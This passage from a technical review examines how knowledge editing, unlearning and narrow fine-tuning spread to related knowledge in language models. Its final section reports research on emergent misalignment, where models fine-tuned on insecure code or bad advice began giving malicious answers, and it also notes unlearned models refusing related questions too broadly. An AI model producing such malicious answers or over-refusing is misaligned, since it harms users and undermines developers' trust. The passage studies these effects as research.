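Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model had output the relevant facts correctly before the edit. The table gives the average accuracy in GPT-2 XL for ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a second network to adjust the gradients used for an edit.

| Question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logical consequence | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
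| Question that goes through the new answer | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Question that reaches the subject through another entity | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other fact about the subject, which should stay the same | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

ROME's use of keys helps explain the first row. The edit changes the value for Prince's key, but a question about Carminowe's siblings uses Carminowe's key, whose value may barely change. Meng and colleagues note the same limitation. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits.

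The last row shows severe spillover to other facts about the edited subject. Spillover was even worse for popular subjects in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which correctly answered only 20.6 percent of such questions after a ROME edit. ROME scored much better on neighboring subjects in CounterFact. The two tests score answers differently, but the leak formula predicts this contrast, because facts about one subject can share a key.

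Accuracy was much higher for other names for the subject, at least 86.8 percent in every setting. This seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that rephrased names have dissimilar keys. But ROME may have inserted a larger change than it needed, in which case even 40 percent of that change could be enough to produce the new answer.

Edits to facts about popular subjects also did worse at updating related answers that should change. In GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on the direct logical consequences of an edit was 53.8 percent for random facts and 5.5 percent for popular subjects. Popular subjects have many more related facts that would need to change.

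Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. For popular subjects in LLaMA, this method reached 57.2 percent accuracy on direct logical consequences, compared with 22.0 percent for ROME. On facts that should stay the same, it reached 78.0 percent, compared with ROME's 20.6 percent. The model could therefore draw many of the missing inferences when the prompt stated the new fact.

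When an edit fails to produce the right answer, it has usually still changed the model's output. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models, and the models had kept their old answer in only 20.5 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, they gave a wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or said something like "unknown". These figures probably understate how often edits fail to change an answer that should change, because keeping the old answer counts as a success on questions where nothing should change.

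### Predicting spread from gradients

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an edit affects a related fact more when the gradients of the two facts are more similar, a measure they call GradSim. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, mainly using the popular subjects from RippleEdits.

For facts that should change, Qin and colleagues measured how often the edited model gave the correct new answer in 50 attempts and how much that answer's log probability had risen. Both measures rose with GradSim, with correlations as high as 0.85. The results fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim is only weakly related to these measures within each cluster.

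For facts that should stay the same, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in log probability. Qin and colleagues take this to confirm that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge should change. But it seriously limits GradSim's use for predicting spillover, because a general measure of shared storage ought to work for both kinds of fact.

The gap may arise partly because GradSim uses the gradient of the edited fact, while the first-order rule requires the actual weight change. GradSim also covers all the model's weights, whereas ROME changes one matrix, using a formula that need not follow the gradient.

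### Predicting spread from hidden states

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler measure, CLaRE. It is the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states, taken at the last token of each fact's subject in the last layer that earlier work identified as important for recalling facts. Computing CLaRE requires no gradients. For GPT-J, it takes about 16 kilobytes of storage per fact, compared with about 24 gigabytes for GradSim.

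They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they selected 1,000 pairs, each with one fact to edit and one control fact to watch. They applied five editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT. They measured how much the control fact changed by the distance between the full lists of logits before and after the edit, and by the absolute change in the log probability of the original answer. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five methods.

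| Model | Measure of change | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Logits | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Log probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | Logits | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Logits | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Log probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

This is consistent with the earlier result that close hidden states alone do not determine the effect of a gradient step. In ROME's formula, the share of the change that reaches another fact depends only on the keys, which the layer computes from hidden states. The backward signals, the other factor in gradient similarity, matter for how later layers process the change. Hidden states should therefore predict the size of the disturbance better for these editing methods than for ordinary fine-tuning.

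CLaRE predicts only the size of a change, so it cannot distinguish intended generalization from unwanted spillover. The distance between logits is an especially imprecise measure of harm because it increases even when every logit rises by the same amount, which is harmless.

The choice of pairs probably also raised the correlations. Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of the logit changes they had observed in a trial with AlphaEdit, one of the five methods. Most pairs in a random sample would probably change very little, which would make them harder to rank. In a separate analysis of individual layers, the paper also reports lower correlations with logit changes for Llama 3. These were 0.62 to 0.71 at the same layer, still well above those for GradSim.

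Edits had little effect on facts whose similarity to the edited fact was below about 0.7, and the effect rose sharply above that. Most pairs of facts had a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6. But in GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, about 11 percent of the collection. Those facts have hidden states similar to that of the Winslet fact, but editing it might leave many of them unchanged.

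Baser and colleagues give several examples of similar facts that they say barely changed. In GPT-2 XL, changing the capital of Denmark from Copenhagen to London altered the log probability of "Stockholm" as Sweden's capital by only 0.07, although the two facts had a similarity of 0.88. Some of their other examples changed more. After an edit to the official language of the Italian Republic, the log probability of "Dutch" for the Dutch Republic changed by 2.12, so its probability rose or fell by a factor of about eight.

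### Separating wanted generalization from spillover

GradSim was tested mainly on wanted changes, and CLaRE on changes of any kind. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined wanted and unwanted changes separately. For each RippleEdits edit, they collected one group of facts that should change and another that should stay the same, then edited GPT-J with five methods.

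On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from a right answer to a wrong one. AlphaEdit had the most spillover of this kind, at 71.2 percent, although it restricts edits to directions that a sample of stored keys does not use. This restriction cannot protect other facts that share the edited subject's key. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, had both the highest rate of correct changes (68.2 percent) and the least spillover (54.5 percent), so better generalization need not mean more spillover.

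Huang and colleagues then ranked the edits by three properties of the unedited model and divided each ranking into thirds:

- Key similarity is the cosine between the keys of the edited fact and the related facts. Spillover increased with it. Wanted changes were most common at moderate similarity and could become less common at high similarity, when closely related facts needed different new answers.
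- Gradient similarity, measured only on the weights of the edited layer, went with more wanted changes for most methods. Its link with spillover was weaker, in line with the GradSim result.
- Neighborhood density measures how tightly the keys of the facts that should stay the same cluster together. Denser groups suffered more spillover without a comparable gain in wanted changes.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. The one with density is the hardest to interpret, because tight clustering should make facts change together but would not, by itself, make them change more often. The tightest groups may contain more facts about a single subject, and those facts have nearly identical keys.

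### Negation and "Syria" as the answer to everything

Some of the clearest failures come from an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. When Qin and colleagues gave edited versions of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 the prompt "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", both models still completed it with "Syria". Across many such edits, the change in the negation's probability increased almost linearly with the change in the original statement's probability. The paper's abstract links its failure cases to very low gradient similarity, but the similarity in this case was very high.

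The way ROME reads keys makes this failure likely. The word "not" comes after DiCaprio's name, so the key at the name's last token is the same with or without "not". The edit therefore makes the same full change at that token in both sentences, and only later layers can respond to the negation. The edit was not optimized for the negated sentence, so it does not help those layers account for the negation.

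The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, though the edit implies the answer should be Arabic. Qin and colleagues call this an over-ripple error. For this question, the gradient for "Syria" was much more similar to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

ROME chooses the new value mainly by how likely it makes the word "Syria" after a prompt about citizenship. In a simplified model with one attention layer between the edit and the output, Yan and colleagues show that the change must push toward the new answer's unembedding and away from the old answer's. A value that just promotes the word "Syria" whenever DiCaprio comes up can meet this requirement. A value that represents DiCaprio as Syrian in a way later layers could use to produce "Arabic" could also meet it, but little in ROME's objective favors that value.

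The reverse problem appears when the same fact is expressed in two languages. Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language and questioned it in the other. Gradient similarity between the two versions was mostly near zero, and the edit usually failed to carry over. An edit can also affect a sentence and its negation almost identically, though they need different answers, so closeness does not reliably match logical relation.

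## How unlearning a topic damages related knowledge

The knowledge a developer wants a model to unlearn often depends on facts the model should keep. For example, biological weapons and vaccines both involve viruses, proteins and immune responses, but a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon should still be able to explain how vaccines work.

### Gradient ascent with a retain term

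Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Because that alone can quickly ruin a model, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on a retain set. Each step works as follows:

1. The software draws one batch of text from the forget set and one from the retain set.
2. It computes the average loss on each batch, and the gradient of each loss.
3. It moves the weights slightly, in the direction that lowers

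$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favors forgetting. The first-order rule gives the effect on a question $q$ that is in neither set. If $g_q$, $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the loss on the question, the forget batch and the retain batch, a step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the question by about

$$\eta \left( \lambda \, g_q \cdot g_f - g_q \cdot g_r \right)$$

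The first term is the damage from forgetting, and the second is the protection from the retain set. If $\lambda$ is 1 and a question about flu vaccines has an inner product of 0.5 with the forget gradient and 0.2 with the retain gradient, the loss on that question rises by $0.3\eta$. A retain set of history articles might preserve the model's grammar and general knowledge, but it would do little to limit the damage to this question.

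Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the correct token becomes less likely. The gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.1 when the model gives the token a probability of 90 percent, and 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 1 percent. Weighted gradient ascent corrects this by multiplying each token's loss by a power of the token's current probability, so the gradient shrinks once the token is unlikely. The gradient also shrinks in negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses only the rejected half of the DPO loss.

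### Why repairing the retain set does not repair its neighbors

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, calculate the damage from gradient ascent in linear regression, where a developer wants to remove a single training example $x_f$. Every step moves the weights along $x_f$, so it moves the output for another example $x_q$ in proportion to their inner product. The benchmark for success is a model retrained from scratch without $x_f$. Compared with that model, the average extra squared error on a retained example is approximately

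$$c \, \sigma^2 \, (x_q \cdot x_f)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data, and $c$ is the same for every retained example. An example whose inner product with $x_f$ is 0.9 therefore has 81 times as much extra error as one whose inner product is 0.1.

In the two-weight model from earlier, suppose the example to forget is (1, 0), the model's error on it is 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. Each step increases that error by 20 percent, so after ten steps the error is 3.1 and the output for (1, 0) has shifted by 2.6. The output for (0.8, 0.6) shifts by 2.1, and the output for (0, 1) does not change.

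Dolgova and Stich also analyze a method that trains a classifier on coin-flip labels for the forget set and true labels for the retain set. They prove that, under idealized conditions, this can restore every retained example and still leave errors on new inputs nearby. Suppose the retain set has one example, (0.8, 0.6), with a correct logit of 1, and the forget set has one example, (1, 0). A model retrained on the retained example alone, with the smallest weights that fit, has weights (0.8, 0.6). It gives a logit of 0.9 to a new input, (0.9, 0.3), halfway between the two examples. Coin-flip labels instead push the forgotten example's logit toward zero. The only weights that give it a logit of 0 and the retained example a logit of 1 are (0, 1.67). A test on the retain set would show no damage from these weights, but they lower the new input's logit to 0.5.

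Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. After gradient ascent, the classifier got 69.6 percent of all test images right, close to the 72.1 percent for a model retrained without the deleted pictures. On test images of couches, it got only 31.0 percent right, compared with 49.6 percent for the retrained model. On the couch pictures that were not deleted, its accuracy was 66.6 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for the retrained model. Across the whole dataset, the classifier deviated more from the retrained model on images whose hidden states were more similar to those of the deleted pictures.

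The experiment does not clearly show the predicted contrast between retained examples and new ones. With random labels, accuracy fell to 88.2 percent on retained couches but stayed at about the retrained model's level on new couches. The theory describes training run to completion, while practical unlearning usually stops much earlier.

### How RMU misdirects hidden states

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on hidden states rather than answers. In its usual form, it has four steps:

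1. The developer chooses a layer and a random direction $u$, and sets a length $c$.
2. For text from the forget set, training moves the layer's hidden states toward $c\,u$.
3. For text from the retain set, training holds the hidden states at the values they had in the original model.
4. The updates change only the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

If $h$ is the hidden state in the model under training and $h_0$ is the one in the original model, the loss is

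$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. After training, the later layers receive a vector that carries little information about the forget text, so they can no longer produce the right answer.

The same feed-forward weights also process all other text. If a passage about vaccines produces keys like those of the forget set and unlike those of the retain set, the edit also pushes its hidden states partly toward $u$. This resembles the leak in ROME. Similarity between hidden states should predict the damage better for RMU than for gradient ascent, because RMU pushes the hidden states of all the forget texts toward the same point.

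### RippleBench: damage at increasing distance

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the damage extends. They started from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that developers use to test whether a model has lost knowledge useful for biological weapons. They built the new benchmark in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 named the main topic of each question, such as *Bacillus anthracis*. This gave 584 seed topics.
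2. For each seed topic, a search system retrieved the 1,000 closest articles from the English Wikipedia, in order of similarity.
3. Claude extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.

The result was 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. For influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include other strains of flu. Articles ranked between 50 and 100 include enteroviruses, those between 250 and 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and those beyond 500 include lists of films.

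Rinberg and colleagues then tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and eight versions of it, each produced by a different unlearning method. They plotted accuracy against each topic's cosine similarity to the seed topic and against its rank. The original model was about equally accurate at every distance. All eight unlearned models did worst near the target and generally improved farther away, but some damage remained beyond rank 50. The table describes six of these models.

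| Method | How it unlearns | Nearest topics | Distant topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent with a retain term | More than 25% below the original | Still clearly below the original |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge | More than 25% below the original | Still clearly below the original |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one without the knowledge | Strong drop | Smooth recovery |
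| RMU | Misdirects hidden states | Strong drop | Recovery with distance |
| RR | Maps hidden states to unrelated, perpendicular ones | Moderate drop | Near the original |
| PB&J | Removes selected directions from hidden states | Moderate drop | Near the original |

Methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to do more damage at ranks 50 and 500. The damage also changed with the amount of training. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight checkpoints from each run and found that accuracy fell steadily under RMU. Under ELM and GradDiff, it dropped early and then partly recovered, with a sharper drop under GradDiff. Stopping ELM or GradDiff too early can therefore leave damage that further training would have partly repaired.

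The pattern also appears in models other than Llama. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B, and the damage curves were nearly identical. They conclude that the curve depends more on the unlearning method than on the model. They also ran RMU on Zephyr.

Some of the lost accuracy is desirable generalization. A developer who removes knowledge of weaponized flu may also want the model to know less about avian influenza, which ranks between 10 and 50 for influenza B, but few would want it to know less about herd immunity. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately do not define an ideal curve.

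The benchmark may exaggerate how far the damage extends. Many articles are neighbors of several seed topics, so each question appears at about eight different distances on average. An article on plasmids is the fifth-closest to horizontal gene transfer, but it could also be the 600th-closest to another seed. Because all the seeds were unlearned together, any loss of accuracy on that article would count at both distances, even if unlearning the closer seed caused it. The distance to the nearest seed would be a better measure.

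Another weakness is that the correct answer is B or C in 82 percent of the questions. A badly damaged model that always answered C would score 44 percent, while one that always answered A would score 10 percent. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons because every model gets the same questions, but that holds only if unlearning does not change a model's tendency to choose particular letters.

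RippleBench's distances between articles come from bge-base, a separate model that turns text into vectors for search. Llama's own hidden states or gradients might rank the same articles differently. When one topic was among the ten closest and the other was far away, crowd workers agreed with the distances about which was closer 85 to 97 percent of the time. When both were distant, they did no better than chance. RippleBench is therefore good evidence that damage follows subject matter, but only indirect evidence that overlapping vectors inside the edited model cause it.

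### Why the test questions fall further than their neighbors

Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the closest neighboring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suggest that unlearning suppresses particular forms of words rather than the underlying concepts, and that words with several meanings, such as "mole", create misleading neighbors.

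Part of the gap comes from using ranks, since even the first-ranked article can be some distance from the seed topic. The gap was substantially smaller when Rinberg and colleagues plotted accuracy against cosine similarity instead. The neighboring questions also test different things from WMDP's. For example, one of the closest neighbors of "2001 anthrax attacks" is the article "Bruce Edwards Ivins", and a model could answer questions about his life without knowing any dangerous biology. The crowd workers found no decline in question quality with distance, but that does not make the two sets of questions equivalent.

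A cleaner test is to ask for the same fact in different words. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) did this with facts from Wikidata, a database of links between entities, such as "Einstein – won – Nobel Prize". They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget the answers to direct questions, then tested it with paraphrases, inverse questions that start from the other end of the link, and questions that need several links. A score of 1 means complete forgetting.

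| Method | Direct | Paraphrase | Inverse | Several links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

NPO affected paraphrases almost as much as direct questions, which suggests that unlearning suppresses more than specific wording. It affected inverse questions much less, a limitation it shares with ROME.

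An edit can thus be both too narrow and too broad. Some prompts may still elicit the target knowledge because their gradients overlap little with those of the training questions. Weak overlaps with many other topics can also add up to noticeable damage.

Dahal and colleagues also tested retained facts about the same subjects, such as where Einstein was born. They measured distance in the database's graph, not in the model, and chose facts whose answers were more than three links away from the forgotten one. The score on these facts fell from 0.73 to 0.51 with the key-based method AlphaEdit, but stayed at 0.75 with gradient ascent and rose to 0.94 with NPO. The rise is hard to interpret, because unlearning should not teach a model new facts. Still, the contrast between AlphaEdit and the other two methods fits the explanation that key-based edits are especially likely to damage other facts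 about the same subject.

In-context unlearning, which adds an instruction to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, did the most damage in this test. It lowered the score on retained facts to 0.27, and the model refused to answer 72 percent of the time. A model can therefore fail on related questions because it refuses too broadly, even if it still has the knowledge.

### Distance measured inside the model

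In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used the edited model's own hidden states to measure how far each retained example was from the forget set. They also measured how much the model's answer changed after unlearning, judged by its overlap in wording with the original answer. Examples closer to the forget set changed more. On a subset of the data, the distances varied by only about 1 percent on average during training, and their order hardly changed. A developer could therefore estimate which knowledge is at risk before unlearning begins.

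Xu and colleagues ran their main experiment on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real-world subjects such as Stephen King. The scores below are for Llama3-8B-Instruct. RULE and KARU are reinforcement learning methods, and KARU is the one they propose.

| Method | Targeted knowledge | Neighboring knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
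| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE with GRPO | 32.5 | 71.9 | 63.3 |
| KARU with GRPO | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

Gradient ascent without a retain term lowered the score on the targeted topic by 8.5 points and the score on neighboring knowledge by 7.8. The other methods lowered the targeted score far more, but they also lowered the neighboring score by about 16 points. General knowledge scores barely changed under any method, so a developer who checked only a general benchmark would miss nearly all of the damage.

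Dahal and colleagues give a mathematical reason why closeness should matter. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the hidden states for two prompts, and let a weight change $\Delta\theta$ move them by $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta z_j$. Then, for a small enough weight change,

$$\lVert \Delta z_j \rVert \geq \lVert \Delta z_i \rVert - K \lVert z_j - z_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$$

for some constant $K$. If the two hidden states are close enough, an edit that moves one must also move the other. But the proof assumes that prompts with close hidden states respond similarly to a weight change, which is much of what it would need to explain. It also shows only that the second hidden state moves, not that the answer changes.

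Correlations with distance could have other causes. For example, the model may know the facts closest to the forget set less securely. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) had already found that every algorithm it tested did worse when the forget and retain sets were mixed in the model's embedding space. But that comparison used different data for each level of mixing, and the data could also have differed in other ways.

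Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7 percent of the text. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. During some training steps, biology articles could change only the reserved weights, a tenth of the other articles ran with those weights switched off, and the rest trained the whole model as usual. The share of steps that used this method ranged from none to all across the six models. The larger the share, the further apart the model's last-layer hidden states for biology and other subjects were.

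Wybitul and colleagues used the same data and three methods to unlearn biology from every model, and compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the loss on other subjects rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. Under the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retained text, it rose about three quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped. The loss rose more on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were left out of the unlearning data, than on less closely related subjects.

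This is the strongest evidence that overlap inside a model causes some of the damage. It does not show that the distance between hidden states is the cause, because the special training also concentrated biology in a small set of weights. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change the overlap alone. Gathering biology into separate weights would directly reduce the gradient inner products between biology and other subjects, and the first-order rule predicts that this would also reduce the damage.

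### Questions with the same form

Distance between topics does not explain everything. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found more damage to questions with a similar sentence structure than to questions about related people. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about ten prominent people and compared three kinds of neighbor. If one of the forgotten questions is "When was J. K. Rowling born?", the neighbors are:

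- questions about someone in the same profession, such as Mark Twain
- questions about someone closely connected to Rowling, such as Emma Watson
- questions with the same form about someone unrelated, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

They found questions with the same form by masking the names and dates and counting the edits needed to turn one question into another. They tested gradient ascent, NPO, DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know". They adjusted all four to produce similar amounts of forgetting.

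Under every method, accuracy and confidence fell most on questions with the same form as the unlearned ones. The drops for the other two kinds of neighbor were about equal. Performance was worst on questions that had the same form and also concerned a related person. The result held in a second test with invented authors and Llama-2-7B-chat.

Chang and Lee also compared questions that had the same form but different subjects. Under most methods, unlearning damaged answers about companies, products and creative works more than answers about people, although all the forgotten facts were about people. If relatedness were the main cause, answers about people should have been damaged most. This result seems to conflict with the finding that a related subject makes the damage worse, but the model may have known the facts about companies and products less securely.

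The finding refutes any account in which "near" means only "about a related subject". It may or may not refute the geometric account, depending on what the hidden states represent. Just before the model answers "When was Nelson Mandela born?", its last hidden state has to make dates more likely, as it does for the question about Rowling. The two questions may therefore have similar hidden states even though Mandela and Rowling have little in common.

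Chang and Lee's test with paraphrases supports this reading. They rewrote every question in three ways and tested the unlearned models again. Performance still dropped more on the questions that had originally shared a form with the forgotten ones. Paraphrasing changes a question's wording but not the kind of fact or answer it asks for, so much of what the paper calls syntactic similarity may be similarity in what the questions ask for.

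Their gradient analysis is less informative because it measures the length of the gradients, while spread depends on whether they point the same way. During gradient ascent on one group of questions, the gradients for other questions with the same form lengthened faster than those for questions with different forms.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) provides more direct evidence by studying the reverse process, in which a model can recover unlearned content when a developer fine-tunes it on harmless text. Text with the same syntax as the unlearned content consistently triggered this recovery, even when the two had no topic in common. The paper attributes this to the two kinds of text having aligned hidden states and gradients. The geometric account would predict this result if hidden states also encode the form of a sentence.

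Form alone cannot explain the damage, though. One model wrote all of RippleBench's questions from the same instructions and in the same multiple-choice format, yet accuracy still varied with distance from the target. The training data may determine whether similarity of form or of topic matters more. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) links the strong effect of syntax to the use of question-and-answer pairs for unlearning. When the forget set repeats a few question patterns hundreds of times, its gradients share those patterns more consistently than anything else.

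### Erasing a concept from an image model

Unlearning also damages related concepts in image generators. Developers usually stop a model from drawing an object by training it to ignore the word for that object. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) shows that methods strong enough to stop horses from reappearing also made pictures of donkeys and zebras visibly worse. Captions and images of these animals share much of their context, such as a field in the background, so training gives the model overlapping representations of them.

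The damage grew with the strength of the erasure and the overlap between concepts. For the STEREO method, the score for preserving other concepts was 31.96 for "castle", which had an overlap of 0.27, and 1.81 for "dog", which had an overlap of 0.89.

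## How fine-tuning on a narrow behavior strengthens related behaviors

Teaching a model a single new fact can make it use a word from that fact where the word doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. After a model learned a made-up text that linked joy with the color vermilion, it began to give vermilion as a color for sand, polluted water and human skin.

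### Priming by a single text

Sun and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords. The keywords were colors, places, jobs and foods, and the texts ranged from plain facts to words in random order. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each text, which they included in 20 to 40 consecutive batches with seven ordinary examples in each batch.

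Sun and colleagues then gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before. The average of these ratios is the priming score. A rare word can score high and still be rare, but the researchers confirmed that the models also produced the keywords more often.

Priming was much weaker when the openings concerned a different theme, though it didn't disappear. The geometry may explain both results. According to Tomihari's analysis, training through the unembedding makes a word more likely in nearly every context, especially where the hidden states resemble those of the training text. Color words are likely to follow any opening about color, so the hidden states of these openings should be similar. However, Sun and colleagues did not measure hidden states or gradients.

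The study compared eight possible predictors of priming that could be measured before training, including the length of the text and the model's loss on it. The best predictor was the probability that the model, before training on the text, gave the keyword at its place in the text. Keywords with a probability below about one in 1,000 caused priming, and more predictable ones caused very little. The pattern held across keywords and in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama). It was clear after a model had seen a text only three times, once every 20 batches.

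A surprising word takes more training to learn, which might explain why learning it causes more priming. Raising a word's probability from 0.001 percent to nearly 100 percent adds about 11.5 to its log probability, while starting from 10 percent adds only 2.3. If the larger increase caused the priming, priming should rise together with the model's memorization of the text. Over the first five training steps, the two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they do not yet know the mechanism.

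An intervention gives better evidence that surprise matters. In the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate ideas that led up to the keyword made it less surprising. This lowered the median priming score by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original texts. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming more than simple rewording or spelling out a text's logical consequences.

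The researchers discovered a second remedy by accident. When they discarded the largest 8 percent of the weight updates, priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96 percent, while the model's memory of the text stayed largely intact. Nobody has explained why discarding the largest updates has this effect.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one kind of task changes its behavior on another. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

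Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, reproduced the effect in five open models. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on insecure or secure code. One insecure example gives every user full access to a log file, whereas a secure example lets only the owner read the file. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for coherence and for alignment with human values. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was reasonably coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

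Before fine-tuning, none of the models gave misaligned answers. After training on insecure code, the smallest model, Gemma-2 2B, gave 97 misaligned answers. In one, it proposed abolishing taxes and starting a cult. Training on incorrect advice had a stronger effect on this model, which gave 297 misaligned answers after health advice, 347 after legal advice and 419 after career advice.

### How one feature could strengthen another

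Minegishi and colleagues explain these results by the overlap between features. They write a hidden state as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$, or how strongly the feature is present:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Suppose fine-tuning moves the hidden state a distance $\alpha$ along the direction for insecure code, $d$. The activation of another feature, with direction $d'$, then changes by

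$$\Delta f' \approx \alpha \, (d' \cdot d)$$

If the insecure-code and toxic-language directions each have length 1 and their cosine is 0.2, a push of 10 units along the insecure-code direction raises the toxic-language feature by 2. The model may then start to produce toxic answers even though no training example contained any.

To measure the overlaps, Minegishi and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions. Its first half computes an activation for every direction, and its second half adds up the directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt state and total activation, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with a few directions. The smallest published autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B have about 16,000 directions,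 compared with 2,304 numbers in each hidden state.

Next, they looked for the directions that represent insecure code. They showed the model secure and insecure examples, each followed by a request to classify the code, and selected the 100 features whose activations correlated best with the "insecure" label. They selected 100 secure features the same way, and 100 toxic features by comparing texts with very high and very low toxicity scores. To compare two groups, they averaged the highest cosines between features from one group and features from the other.

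In Gemma-2 2B, the similarity to toxic features was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. The figure for secure code is about what chance would produce, because the largest cosine between one random direction and 100 others in a space of this size averages about 0.05. The three kinds of bad advice had similarities of 0.254 to 0.280, while correct advice stayed near 0.05.

The method leaves some doubt about what the selected features represent. When a request asks the model to classify code, the hidden state at the end of the request is used to produce the verdict, so some "insecure" features may represent a negative judgment rather than anything about code. The two groups may also share features. A shared feature has a cosine of 1 with itself, and 17 shared features out of 100 would be enough to raise the average from 0.047 to 0.209. Minegishi and colleagues do not report how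 many features the groups shared. Shared features would still link insecure code to toxicity, but training would then strengthen those toxic features directly, rather than through other features with similar directions.

### Does similarity predict misalignment?

The table gives the results for all five models.

| Model | Secure–toxic similarity | Insecure–toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
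|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
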